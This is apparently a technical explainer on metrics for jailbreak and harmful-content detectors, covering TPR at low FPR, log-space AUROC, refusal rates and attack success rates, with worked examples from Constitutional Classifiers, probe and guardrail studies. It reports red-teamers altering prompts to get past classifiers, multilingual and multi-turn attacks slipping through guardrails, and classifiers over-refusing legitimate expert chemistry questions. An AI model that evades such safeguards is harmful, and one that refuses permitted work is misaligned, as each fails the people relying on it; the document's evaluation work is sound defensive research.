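| TPR at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% |

The accuracy figure is measured at the default threshold, which few services could use because the model with reasoning flagged 15.3% of safe content there. Its TPR rises with the FPR limit, to 32.2% at an FPR of 3% and 46.0% at 5%. On the XSTest benchmark, it caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at the default threshold and none at an FPR of 1%.

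To find out why, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and recorded the score. The score for one harmless request, for a video script about making money with AI tools, rose from 9% unsafe to 99%. On average, the scores of false alarms climbed steadily as the reasoning went on. Reasoning pushes scores towards 0% or 100%, whether or not the verdict is right. False alarms then score as high as correct detections, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the false alarms also excludes most of the harmful content.

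Reasoning can also raise the TPR. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 from the document task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a TPR of 70.6% at 1% FPR with reasoning and 26.6% without. It raised few false alarms on this set, only 2.4% at the default threshold. Across the document benchmarks, QwQ-32B had a TPR of 39.2% with reasoning, 51.8% without and 58.0% when the scores from the two modes were averaged. Averaging also gave slightly higher accuracy than either mode.

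TPR at a fixed FPR also depends on how the model expresses its score. When Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, its average TPR at 1% FPR on the safety benchmarks was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, compared with 16.8% and 30.6% when they used token probabilities. On several benchmarks the stated numbers gave a TPR of zero, which they attribute to coarse scores. If 3% of harmless exchanges tie at the highest score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%, so the only way to stay within a 1% FPR is to flag nothing.

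These benchmarks mostly test content moderation rather than jailbreak detection, and an FPR of 1% is ten times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues used. The results also seem to use a separate threshold for each benchmark, whereas a deployed detector would use one for all its traffic. But the 26-point gap is large, and the direction was the same for most models and benchmarks. Anyone who chose the detector by accuracy would have picked the wrong mode for a service with a strict limit on false alarms.

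### The benign set is part of the metric

An FPR depends on the set of harmless exchanges used to measure it, because a detector flags some sets much more often than others at the same threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. One detector's FPR on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. On WildChat, the other set of real conversations, the Dolly thresholds gave an FPR above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

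Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, with only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly raise the realised rate to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. When they recalibrated the first detector on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with Dolly, so the gap came from the type of prompt rather than the small sample size.

Correcting the threshold lowered detection sharply. A linear probe on Llama 2 caught 95.4% of attacks on average with the Dolly threshold and 70.5% with the ToxicChat threshold. On Vicuna, the figures were 76.5% and 40.3%. A paper could report any of these as "TPR at 5% FPR", so results with that label are comparable only if the benign sets are comparable.

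Ordinary chat is the natural choice for a general service, but it contains few of the conversations most likely to cause trouble. Suppose 0.5% of a service's harmless traffic consists of expert questions about chemistry and biology. A detector flags 10% of those and 0.05% of everything else. Its overall FPR is

0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%

It meets the limit, but half of its false alarms are on the scientists' conversations, and one in ten of those conversations is blocked. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar difference: their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their external classifiers did, although each flagged 0.1% of WildChat. A service for researchers would need to set its threshold on its own traffic, and a separate FPR for expert questions is worth reporting for any service. Even WildChat only approximates live traffic, and the refusal rates of Anthropic's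 systems in production differed from their 0.1% on WildChat.

Deliberately borderline prompts raise the threshold, whereas easy ones lower it. A question about how to kill a computer process is harmless, but it shares words with harmful requests. Keeping false positives to 1% on a set of such prompts requires a very high threshold, so the TPR will be low. Sim and Park argue that borderline cases largely determine how a detector behaves at low FPRs. That makes them useful as a stress test, but a rate measured on them is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would be refused. When they are mixed with ordinary prompts, as in the 450 queries used for diffusion language models, the threshold depends on the proportion of each.

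Labelling errors can also distort TPR at a low FPR. Suppose that eight of the 11,000 exchanges in a "benign" set are actually harmful, and that a good detector gives them the eight highest scores. At an apparent FPR of 0.1%, they take up eight of the 11 places above the threshold. Only the other three are false alarms, so the true FPR is about 0.03%. If D's curve continues downwards at the same slope, its measured TPR drops from 40% to about 12%. At an FPR of 5%, there are 550 places above the threshold, so the same eight errors would hardly matter.

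This error makes a detector look worse than it is, and it penalises good detectors most, because they rank the mislabelled exchanges higher than poor ones do. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that thresholds from mislabelled data can be too strict, and corrects them by choosing a lower-ranked score, which requires some knowledge of how common the errors are. With only a few dozen exchanges near the threshold, reading them is simpler. The readers shouldn't know the scores, and they should check the top exchanges of every detector in the comparison. If they correct labels for only one detector, its TPR rises for reasons unrelated to its quality.

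### One point and its noise

The main complaint about the metric is that it is noisy. So few false positives determine the threshold that two groups with different samples could rank the same pair of detectors differently. Averaging the TPR over a range of low FPRs, on a logarithmic scale, uses more of the data and gives a more stable result.

However, a deployed detector has one threshold, and whoever sets it has only a finite sample of benign traffic and will get it slightly wrong. If D's detection rate then varies between 25% and 53%, its deployer needs to know that, and a steadier average would hide it. The noise is a good reason to collect more benign exchanges and report the interval, but only a weak reason to use a different metric.

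The reply is less convincing when nobody knows the eventual operating point. A research group that publishes a probe can't know whether users will run it at an FPR of 0.1% or 5%. The group can report TPR at several FPRs chosen in advance, as Tehabsim and colleagues do with 1% and 5%, but readers still have to decide which one to rank by.

Pairing removes some of the noise from a comparison between two detectors. The researcher scores both on the same exchanges, uses the same resample for both in each bootstrap round, and records the difference between their TPRs. A harmless conversation that scores high on both detectors raises both thresholds, so part of its effect cancels. If the bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero, the data don't show which detector is better at that FPR.

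## Log-space AUROC: averaging detection over low false-positive rates

Log-space AUROC is the average true-positive rate (TPR) over a stated range of low false-positive rates (FPRs), with each factor of ten in the FPR weighted equally. Researchers use it because ROC-AUC gives nearly all its weight to high FPRs, while the TPR at a single low FPR can depend on a handful of harmless exchanges.

### Calculating the average

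If TPR(f) is a detector's TPR at an FPR of f, and the range runs from a to b, then

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ TPR(f)/f df, from f = a to f = b

The integral is the area under the ROC curve when the FPR axis is logarithmic. Dividing by f produces the logarithmic spacing, in which 0.1% to 1% covers the same length as 1% to 10%. Dividing the area by the length of the axis, ln(b/a), gives the average TPR along it, so a perfect detector scores 1 over any range.

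Log-space AUROC is also the mean of a per-attack score that depends on the lowest FPR at which the detector flags the attack. With a range of 0.1% to 10%, an attack scores 1 if the detector flags it at 0.1% or below, 0.5 if the detector first flags it at 1%, and 0 if the detector flags it only at 10% or above.

Detector A from the ROC-AUC examples has a TPR of 0.6 + 0.4f, and detector B has a TPR of 5f up to an FPR of 20%. Over the range from 0.1% to 10%, they score

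A: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.099 / ln 100 = 0.609

B: 5 × 0.099 / ln 100 = 0.107

A random detector, whose TPR equals its FPR, has a log-space AUROC of 0.099 / ln 100 = 0.021. B had a higher ROC-AUC than A, 0.90 against 0.80, but A has a much higher log-space AUROC, and a developer who can tolerate few false alarms would also prefer A.

The result depends on the range:

| Range of FPRs | A | B | Random detector |
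|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | 0.609 | 0.107 | 0.021 |
| 0.01% to 10% | 0.606 | 0.072 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% to 100% | 0.658 | 0.377 | 0.145 |

Extending the range down to 0.01% cuts B's score by a third, because the average now covers three factors of ten instead of two and B catches only about 0.2% of attacks in the added one. A's score hardly changes because its curve is nearly flat. The change depends on the shape of each curve, so log-space AUROCs with different ranges can't be compared, and no fixed factor converts one to the other.

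The integration method also matters if a researcher samples the curve at only a few points. B's TPRs at 0.1%, 1% and 10% are 0.5%, 5% and 50%. Rectangles that use the TPR at each interval's left edge give 0.03, and trapezoids give 0.15, while the true value is 0.107. Using every step of the measured curve, or the credits for single attacks, avoids this error.

### Drug screening and partial areas

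Virtual drug screening had the same problem earlier. A program ranks a library of chemical compounds by how well each should bind to a protein, and chemists can test only the top of the list. *Virtual screening of potentially endocrine-disrupting chemicals against nuclear receptors* measures such rankings with logAUC, citing Mysinger and Shoichet. The metric plots the share of active compounds found against the share of the list examined, on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%, and divides the area under the curve by the length of the axis. The study also reports how concentrated the active compounds are in the top 1% of the list. It uses logAUC so that the result doesn't depend on that arbitrary cut-off, which is the same argument jailbreak researchers make against using a single FPR.

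On this scale a random ranking scores 14.5 out of 100, and a ranking that finds active compounds at twice the random rate scores 24.5. The formula above gives the same two values for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 100%. A score of 14.5 is therefore no better than random in drug screening, but over the range from 0.1% to 10% it would be nearly seven times the random score.

*DockStream*, which describes software for the same kind of screening, uses a related metric with no lower FPR limit and no division by the length of the axis. It averages log₁₀(1/f) over the active compounds, where f is the FPR at which the ranking reaches each one. A random ranking scores 0.434. The metric has no maximum, because f is zero for a compound that ranks above every inactive one. An "area under the logarithmic ROC curve" may be on any of these scales, so a paper that reports one needs to give the formula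 as well as the range.

Cañas and Kerekes (2026) do give it in *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection*. They study how to detect rare objects in aerial images that record many wavelengths of light. They divide the log-weighted area by the length of the axis over the range they tested. In their example, three ROC curves with ordinary areas between 0.9 and 1.0 have log-weighted areas between 0.27 and 0.90. They trace the metric to logAUC and partial AUC.

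Partial AUC is the area under part of the ROC curve, usually between two FPRs, with FPR on a linear axis. Dividing it by the width of that range gives an average TPR, as in log-space AUROC, but log-space AUROC gives more weight to the lower FPRs. Between 0.1% and 10%, the FPRs above 1% take up 91% of a linear axis and half of a logarithmic one. Detector B's average TPR is 0.25 on the linear axis and 0.107 on the logarithmic one, while detector A's barely differs (0.62 and 0.61).

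Wechsung and Konietschke (2021), in *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves*, give a medical example of why the full area can mislead. Three markers for prostate cancer, measured in 146 patients, had clearly different ROC curves in the middle of the plot, but their order reversed towards the ends, and the full areas did not differ significantly. They also object to partial areas with a lower FPR limit, because a threshold shouldn't need a minimum FPR to count as relevant. They prefer to set a maximum FPR and a minimum TPR.

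The objection also applies to log-space AUROC, but this metric needs a lower limit because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. As the limit gets lower, the average approaches the TPR at an FPR of zero, which is 60% for A and 0% for B. Any fixed limit excludes performance below it, so over the range from 0.1% to 10%, a detector that catches 60% of attacks at an FPR of 0.01% scores the same as an otherwise identical one that catches none at that FPR.

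### Probes against separate classifiers

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses log-space AUROC as its main metric for jailbreak detectors. This Anthropic project, which preceded *Constitutional Classifiers++*, studied whether a detector could reuse computation that the protected model already does. The detectors read only the prompt, since prompts make up most of the text that such a system processes. A prompt classifier also sees the same input as the protected model, so the two can share computation.

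The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half seeking information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote them from a constitution, and the team then altered them with jailbreak templates, ciphers and translations. The attack set combined about 4,000 prompts from a fixed list of dangerous biology questions, altered using some methods absent from the training data, with 2,500 prompts that human red-teamers had used against an earlier defence to get answers that an output classifier judged harmful. The benign set included OR-Bench, which has many harmless prompts that look harmful, so the team expected far more false positives than on ordinary traffic.

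They gave three reasons for the metric: performance at low FPRs determines whether a classifier is fit for production, ROC-AUC is unreliable there, and the TPR at a single FPR is too noisy. They used FPRs from 0.1% to 10% and averaged the scores of trained models over three orderings of the training data. They did not state whether they divided the area by the length of the log-FPR axis. This doesn't affect their ranking of detectors, since the divisor would be the same for all of them, but it matters when comparing their values with another paper's.

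The comparison covered linear probes, copies of the protected model with only the last layers retrained, and separate classifiers of several sizes. The compute figures below are fractions of the compute the protected model uses. Those for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential.

| Detector | Added computation | Separate classifiers with similar log-space AUROC |
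|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | about 4% | one costing 25% |
| Probe with a running average over tokens | about 0.1% | between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question about harm | about 3% | between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the mean of all tokens | about 0.1% | worse than one costing 0.6% |

The running-average probe and the mean probe were trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores at test time. The mean dilutes a short dangerous passage in a long prompt, whereas the running-average probe takes the highest value that its average reaches. Because of this difference, the running-average probe beat a classifier that uses 2% of the model's computation, while the mean probe lost to one that uses 0.6%.

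Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve results beyond the variation between training runs. The models with retrained layers also had much higher losses on held-out training data than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test set, so a developer choosing by that loss would have discarded the retrained layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger underlying model generalises better to unfamiliar attacks, a gain that can't be measured on data resembling the training set.

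The red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes, which use a Claude 3 model's activations, so none of them had targeted these detectors. The team warns that probes could do worse relative to separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. The results support the claim that a probe that adds almost no compute can match a small separate classifier on earlier attacks aimed at other models, and the team asks for adaptive testing before anyone deploys one.

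### The same improvement on three metrics

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) compare their probe with a baseline, the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on ROC-AUC, TPR at a fixed FPR and log-space AUROC. They wanted fewer false alarms when harmless conversations mention dangerous biology or chemistry. The baseline's training gives most weight to the highest-scoring stretches of text. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so one alarming word counts for less, and its training penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges.

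The main tests used three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. For biology there were two test sets. One combines about 7,000 red-team exchanges with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The other, Bio-Conv, is a private collection of biology conversations, some of which violate policy. Averaged over both sets, the probes for Llama 3.1 compare as follows:

| Metric | Baseline probe | New probe | Reported gain |
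|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 97.40% | 98.21% | 0.81 points |
| Log-space AUROC | 65.35% | 82.15% | 16.80 points |
| TPR at 1% FPR | not tabulated | not tabulated | 35.55% |

The paper's introduction gives the gain in log-space AUROC as "16.80%", which the tables show is a difference in percentage points. The relative increase would be about 26%. The TPR gain is harder to interpret because He and colleagues plot the two rates without listing them, and the abstract calls the gain an improvement "relative to" the baselines, which could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the baseline caught 50% of attacks, a relative increase of 35.55% would raise that to 68%, while an increase of 35.55 percentage points would raise it to 86%.

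Their appendix on log-space AUROC gives the same range, 0.1% to 10%, and reasons similar to those of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. It has no formula, but the area must be normalised because the scores are percentages and reach 100% on one test set. Without normalisation, the maximum area over this range would be 2 with base-10 logarithms and 4.6 with natural logarithms.

The gain of 16.80 points in log-space AUROC, compared with 0.81 in ROC-AUC, may partly reflect the log scale magnifying the same information. To help check this, Tehabsim and colleagues use a reference detector whose scores for attacks and for harmless exchanges follow two bell curves of equal width. ROC-AUC determines the whole ROC curve of such a detector, so a rise in ROC-AUC from 97.40% to 98.21% would raise its log-space AUROC from about 66% to about 73%. That accounts for roughly 7 of the 16.8 points. The estimate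 is crude, because the published figures are averages over two test sets, but it suggests that more than half of the gain comes from a change in the curve's shape at low FPRs, which barely affects ROC-AUC.

Most of the gain also comes from one test set, Bio-Conv. On the set with WildChat conversations, the new probe raised log-space AUROC from 86.7% to 94.1% for Qwen3 and from 94.2% to 95.2% for Gemma 2. On Bio-Conv, scores calculated from the published averages rose from about 35% to 67% for Qwen3 and from about 47% to 74% for Gemma 2. For Llama 3.1, a different baseline reached 53.5% on Bio-Conv, against 68.3% for the new probe, although that baseline can only score complete exchanges. The improvement is much larger where harmless conversations resemble attacks than on ordinary chat, where it is small. Outsiders can't examine Bio-Conv to see which kind of traffic it resembles.

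In the chemistry tests, the metric depended strongly on the harmless set. The attacks were the same 895 exchanges throughout, but the new probe for Llama 3.1 scored 99.9% against exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, 87.6% against random WildChat conversations and 68.0% against WildChat conversations about chemistry. Averaged over seven harmless sets, its lead over the baseline is about 2.8 points for both Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 in the tables, but 4.0 and 7.9 points respectively in the text. For Llama 3.1, the 2.8-point lead is close to the new probe's standard deviation between training runs, which was 2.6 points.

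He and colleagues also trained separate classifiers. On the biology sets, the probe for Llama 3.1 did about as well as the classifier (82.2% against 82.4%), with about 262,000 parameters instead of 90 million. On six test sets about other high-stakes situations, the probe did worse (66.5% against 74.0%). They acknowledge that the evaluation is largely static and doesn't cover attackers who optimise against the probe.

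### How much noise the average removes

Averaging makes log-space AUROC less sensitive to sudden jumps in the curve. Tehabsim and colleagues saw detection of one attack family jump from 11.4% to 100% between FPRs of 5.4% and 7.6%. For that family, log-space AUROC from 0.1% to 10% FPR must lie between 0.07 and 0.23, because the jump is so near the top of the range.

The gain in stability is smaller when the curve is smooth. Suppose a detector's TPR rises by 25 points for every tenfold increase in FPR, and a researcher has 11,000 harmless exchanges. The thresholds then vary from sample to sample, and treating them as ranked random draws gives the standard deviation that this variation causes in each metric:

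| Metric | Standard deviation from the harmless sample |
|---|---|
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 3.3 points |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 1.0 point |
| Log-space AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 1.0 point |

The average is much steadier than the TPR at the lowest FPR in the range, but no steadier than the TPR at 1% FPR, the middle of the range on a logarithmic axis. One unusually high-scoring harmless exchange raises many thresholds at once, so the errors at neighbouring FPRs are strongly correlated and averaging cancels little of them. He and colleagues found that log-space AUROC closely tracked the TPR at 1% FPR, and gave this as a reason to use log-space AUROC alone in most of their paper. The finding equally supports reporting the TPR at 1% FPR, which is easier to interpret.

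With 1,000 harmless exchanges, one false alarm is an FPR of 0.1%. The range from 0.1% to 0.2%, where the detector may raise one false alarm, carries 15% of the weight, and the ten highest-scoring harmless exchanges determine about half of the result.

Smaller harmless sets can't measure FPRs at the lower end of the range. SmolInstruct, one of the harmless sets in the chemistry tests, has only 50 items, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 2%. On a stepped ROC curve, the TPR from 0.1% to just below 2% is therefore the TPR with no false alarms. That stretch covers 65% of the logarithmic range, so about two-thirds of the score depends on the highest-scoring harmless item.

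### Where the weight lies

A log-space AUROC from 0.1% to 10% gives half its weight to FPRs above 1%, but refusing more than one harmless conversation in a hundred would be unacceptable in most services. Cunningham and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat, which is the lower limit of the range. In a trial that ran alongside the live service, their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which is below the range.

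The mismatch can reverse a ranking. Detector C from the previous section catches 70% of attacks at both 0.1% and 1% FPR, while D catches 40% and 90%. Suppose C stays at 70% up to an FPR of 10%, and D keeps rising at the same rate on the log scale until it catches every attack at about 1.6%. C's log-space AUROC is then 0.70 and D's is 0.82. A service that runs at an FPR of 0.1% and chose D for its higher score would miss 60% of attacks, compared with 30% for C.

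One argument for the range is that FPRs on a difficult harmless set overstate those on ordinary traffic. If the benign set includes OR-Bench, a threshold that flags 1% of the set might flag far less than 1% of real conversations, so part of the upper half of the range could be relevant to deployment. The size of this difference has to be measured by applying the same thresholds to ordinary conversations. The argument doesn't apply to a set such as WildChat, which already consists of ordinary conversations.

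The upper end also matters for the first stage of a cascade. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, this stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. The usual range therefore runs from the FPR of a system that refuses conversations to that of a first-stage filter, and most of the average's weight falls on FPRs between the two, where neither operates. A developer who knows which job a detector will do can choose a narrower range around its expected FPR, such as 0.03% to 0.3% for refusals, if the harmless set is large enough. At an FPR of 0.03%, 10,000 harmless exchanges allow only three false alarms.

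## Refusal rate and attack success rate

Refusal rate is the share of a specified set of exchanges that the system blocks. Attack success rate is the share of recorded attacks that get past the defence and produce an answer graded harmful. Unlike ROC-AUC, log-space AUROC and TPR at a fixed FPR, these metrics don't require a detector that gives scores, so researchers can use them for any part of a defence, including a system prompt, and for the complete system.

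What a refusal rate measures depends on the set:

| Exchanges | What their refusal rate measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Mostly a cost to users |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | Over-refusal, a cost to users with sensitive but legitimate questions |
| Harmful prompts | Apparent protection |

A refusal rate of 5% would be far too high on ordinary traffic and would mean almost no protection on harmful prompts, but it might be acceptable on borderline prompts. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifiers added at most 5 percentage points of refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

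The refusal rate also depends on which refusals it includes, because either the model or a classifier can refuse a request. The total refusal rate includes both. The classifier's flag rate includes every request the classifier flags, even those the model would have refused anyway. The increase in refusals after adding the classifier excludes those requests and measures only the answers that users lose because of the classifier.

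### Attacks in ordinary traffic

Live traffic contains some attacks, so the share of it that a classifier flags has two parts. If p is the share of attacks in the traffic, then

flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose 0.02% of exchanges are attacks, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 0.03%. The flag rate is then 0.018% + 0.030% = 0.048%. In a million exchanges, the classifier flags 180 attacks and about 300 harmless exchanges, so over a third of its flags are correct. Treating the flag rate as the FPR would overstate the FPR by 60%.

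A production refusal rate does give an upper limit for the FPR, because the attacks can only add to it. But it puts no useful limit on the TPR, as three invented cases show:

| Attacks in traffic | TPR | FPR | Flag rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 90% | 0.030% | 0.048% | 37.5% |
| 0.02% | 0% | 0.048% | 0.048% | 0% |
| 0.001% | 90% | 0.047% | 0.048% | 1.9% |

The classifier in the second row catches no attacks, yet its refusal rate matches the others. A low refusal rate is therefore not evidence of robustness. The rate can even fall because a defence got worse. If attackers found a new technique that cut the TPR in the first row from 90% to 45%, the refusal rate would drop from 0.048% to 0.039%, which would look like an improvement for users.

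A developer can estimate the FPR by having people read a sample of the flagged exchanges and count the real attacks. The TPR is much harder to estimate, because the missed attacks are among the unflagged exchanges. The first row has 20 missed attacks in a million exchanges, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 unflagged exchanges to find one.

### Published production figures

The best-known refusal figure for Constitutional Classifiers, 0.38%, is the percentage-point increase in refusals with the classifiers on, rather than the total refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues measured it by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals with and without chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The increase amounts to about 19 conversations. A count of 19 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 30, or 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

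Two other systems in the same paper had much higher rates. The prototype that the red-teamers attacked refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version, trained on the prototype's broader list of CBRN subjects, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on that traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues report the share of production queries that each of four later systems refused:

| System | Refusal rate in production |
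|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% |

The fourth figure comes from a trial run alongside the live service, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The main text gives no dates for the other three. If those figures come from other months or other models' traffic, the share of attacks may have differed. The final system's rate is 0.014 percentage points above the cascade's. With a TPR of 90%, a rise in the share of attacks from 0.02% to 0.036% would be enough to explain that gap.

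In its summary of the work, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and calls it an 87% drop from the original system. The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, which includes any real attacks. The 87% also compares this share with the 0.38-point increase from the earlier paper. Other baselines give very different results:

| Baseline | Rate | Drop to 0.05% |
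|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers for all CBRN subjects, false-positive rate | 1.74% | 97% |
| 2025 classifiers for chemical weapons, increase in refusals | 0.38% | 87% |
| Last-generation system as built for the 2026 paper, share of queries refused | 0.073% | 32% |

The last row is the closest match, because both figures are shares of production queries and both systems cover CBRN subjects. The 0.38% differs from the 0.05% in subject, model and unit. A rate per conversation tends to be higher than a rate per query, because a conversation can contain several queries that could each trigger a refusal. But an increase in refusal rate leaves out flags on requests the model would have refused anyway, which makes the older system look better than its flag rate would.

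### Thresholds that move from one kind of traffic to another

All three systems refused a smaller share of queries in production than the 0.1% used to set their thresholds on WildChat, a public dataset. The last-generation system refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%, with thresholds that each gave a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The cascade refused 0.036%. The team had set its second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when run alone, so some of the cascade's gap may come from exchanges that the first stage never passed on.

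All three systems refused less than planned. This is good for users, but a developer willing to accept a 0.1% refusal rate in production could have set lower thresholds and caught at least as many attacks. The detector in *SALLIE* far exceeded its limit on new data, so developers can't assume that production rates will be lower than planned.

The gap between refusal rates on WildChat and on production traffic also varied between systems. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier had the same rate on WildChat, but the last-generation system refused almost twice as much production traffic. Comparing systems at 0.1% on WildChat therefore doesn't ensure that they refuse a service's own users equally often. Here the difference doesn't weaken the argument for the exchange classifier, because it refused less and red-teamers also found fewer vulnerabilities in it per query. If it had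 refused more, some of its extra robustness might have come from a stricter setting on live traffic.

### Over-refusal on borderline prompts

A low average on ordinary traffic can hide frequent refusals of expert questions, as in the earlier example of scientists' conversations. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on several sets:

| Exchanges | Refusals by the classifiers |
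|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (increase) |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.50% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% (increase) |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark | 26.05% |

The same classifiers that barely affected the average user blocked about a quarter of the graduate-level chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited ability in difficult chemistry. At equal robustness, larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on both exam sets.

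The WildChat figure is in addition to the 3.6% of conversations that the model itself declined, so users would have been refused in about 7% of conversations. The team used a language model to build this set, keeping only conversations it rated as almost certainly about chemistry. Its instructions concerned only the topic, so some of these conversations may contain requests that deserved a refusal, in which case the true over-refusal rate is lower.

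*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, tested guardrails (detectors placed around a model) on two harmless sets: 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench. The highest false-positive rate was 8.3% on the everyday instructions and 22.1% on the borderline prompts. A different guardrail had the highest rate on each set, so the one that most affects ordinary users isn't necessarily the one that most affects users with sensitive questions.

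Reading the response reduced over-refusal. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged more than 10% of OR-Bench when it read only the prompt and less than 5% when it also read the response. This is probably because a question that sounds dangerous often gets a clearly harmless response.

In the same comparison, a filter that blocks improbable text had the lowest false-positive rate on OR-Bench but let through 95.8% of attacks on average. It gave no protection, since the attack success rate was 23.9% with the filter and 23.7% without it.

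### Refusals that come from the model

A high refusal rate on harmful prompts can also mislead, because the model may be doing most of the refusing. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues report both the share of attacks that pass the guardrail and the share that succeed against the guardrail and model together. One of their recorded sets is 315 harmful requests in Bengali, from a collection called MultiJail. Against Llama 3 8B, an open model, they found:

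| Guardrail | Attacks that pass the guardrail | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.4% |
| PromptGuard, Meta's first version | 100% | 4.4% |
| WildGuard, reading the prompt | 79.7% | 4.4% |
| GradientCuff, which uses the model's gradients | 14.9% | 1.6% |

PromptGuard blocks none of the 315 attacks, yet only 14 succeed. WildGuard blocks about 64, but the number that succeed stays at 14. The model would presumably have refused those 64 or given an answer that the grader rejected. GradientCuff blocks 85% and reduces the successes from 14 to 5. Reporting only the share of attacks that fail would give PromptGuard 95.6% and GradientCuff 98.4%.

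The share of attacks that pass a guardrail may not be comparable between guardrails that read only the prompt and those that also read the response. GuardReasoner, which writes out an analysis before its verdict, let through 28.0% of attacks when it read the prompt and 14.1% when it also read the response, but the attack success rates were almost the same, at 13.5% and 14.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the version reading responses overlaps more with the model's own refusals. However, in all nine tests of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard and WildGuard on responses, the pass rate equals the success rate. The pass rate for responses therefore seems to leave out attacks that the model had already refused, while the pass rate for prompts includes them.

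Attack success rates for the complete system can reveal problems that a detection rate misses. On 600 recorded multi-turn attacks, SmoothLLM, a wrapper that votes over altered copies of a prompt, raised the attack success rate from 22.7% to 89.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute its weak results to the fact that small alterations mainly disrupt attacks that depend on an exact string of characters. That would explain why SmoothLLM didn't lower the success rate, but not why the rate rose.

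An attack may also fail because it never worked on any model. Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme against systems with more and more protection:

| System | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| The same model with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

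Even the model with no safety training "resists" 84% of these prompts. Sharma and colleagues think this is because red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so the answers no longer matched what the grader checked for. The final 0.5% looks much less impressive when compared with the starting point of 14%.

A relative reduction corrects for the starting point. If s₀ is the success rate without the classifiers and s₁ the rate with them, then

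relative reduction = 1 − s₁/s₀

For the red-teaming prompts this is 1 − 0.5/14, or about 96%. On the held-out attacks from the same paper, the improved classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a relative reduction of 95%. The two final rates differ almost ninefold, yet both sets of classifiers removed about the same share of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The systems and subjects differ, so this doesn't prove the two sets are equally good, but comparing 0.5% with 4.4% directly would be wrong.

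On the held-out attacks, the relative reduction in attack success rate is also nearly the same as the share of all attacks that failed, 95.6%, because the model alone stopped only 14% of attacks. If the model alone had stopped 80%, a final success rate of 4.4% would still mean that 95.6% of attacks failed, but the classifiers would have stopped only 78% of the attacks that succeeded against the model alone.

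### Answers that are no use to the attacker

An attack success rate depends on a grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Early studies often used a list of refusal phrases and counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with one. This method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but an answer without a refusal may be vague, wrong or about something else. Other studies reused classifiers for toxic language, which can flag an insult that doesn't answer the question and miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language.

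Souly and colleagues addressed the problem in 2024 with StrongREJECT, a benchmark whose grader scores answers by degree. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), the grader gives refusals a zero, rates other answers for how convincing and how specific they are, and combines the two ratings into a score from 0 to 1. If both ratings ran from 1 to 5 and counted equally, an answer rated 5 for convincingness and 2 for specificity would score about 0.63, whereas matching against a list of refusal phrases would count it as a complete success.

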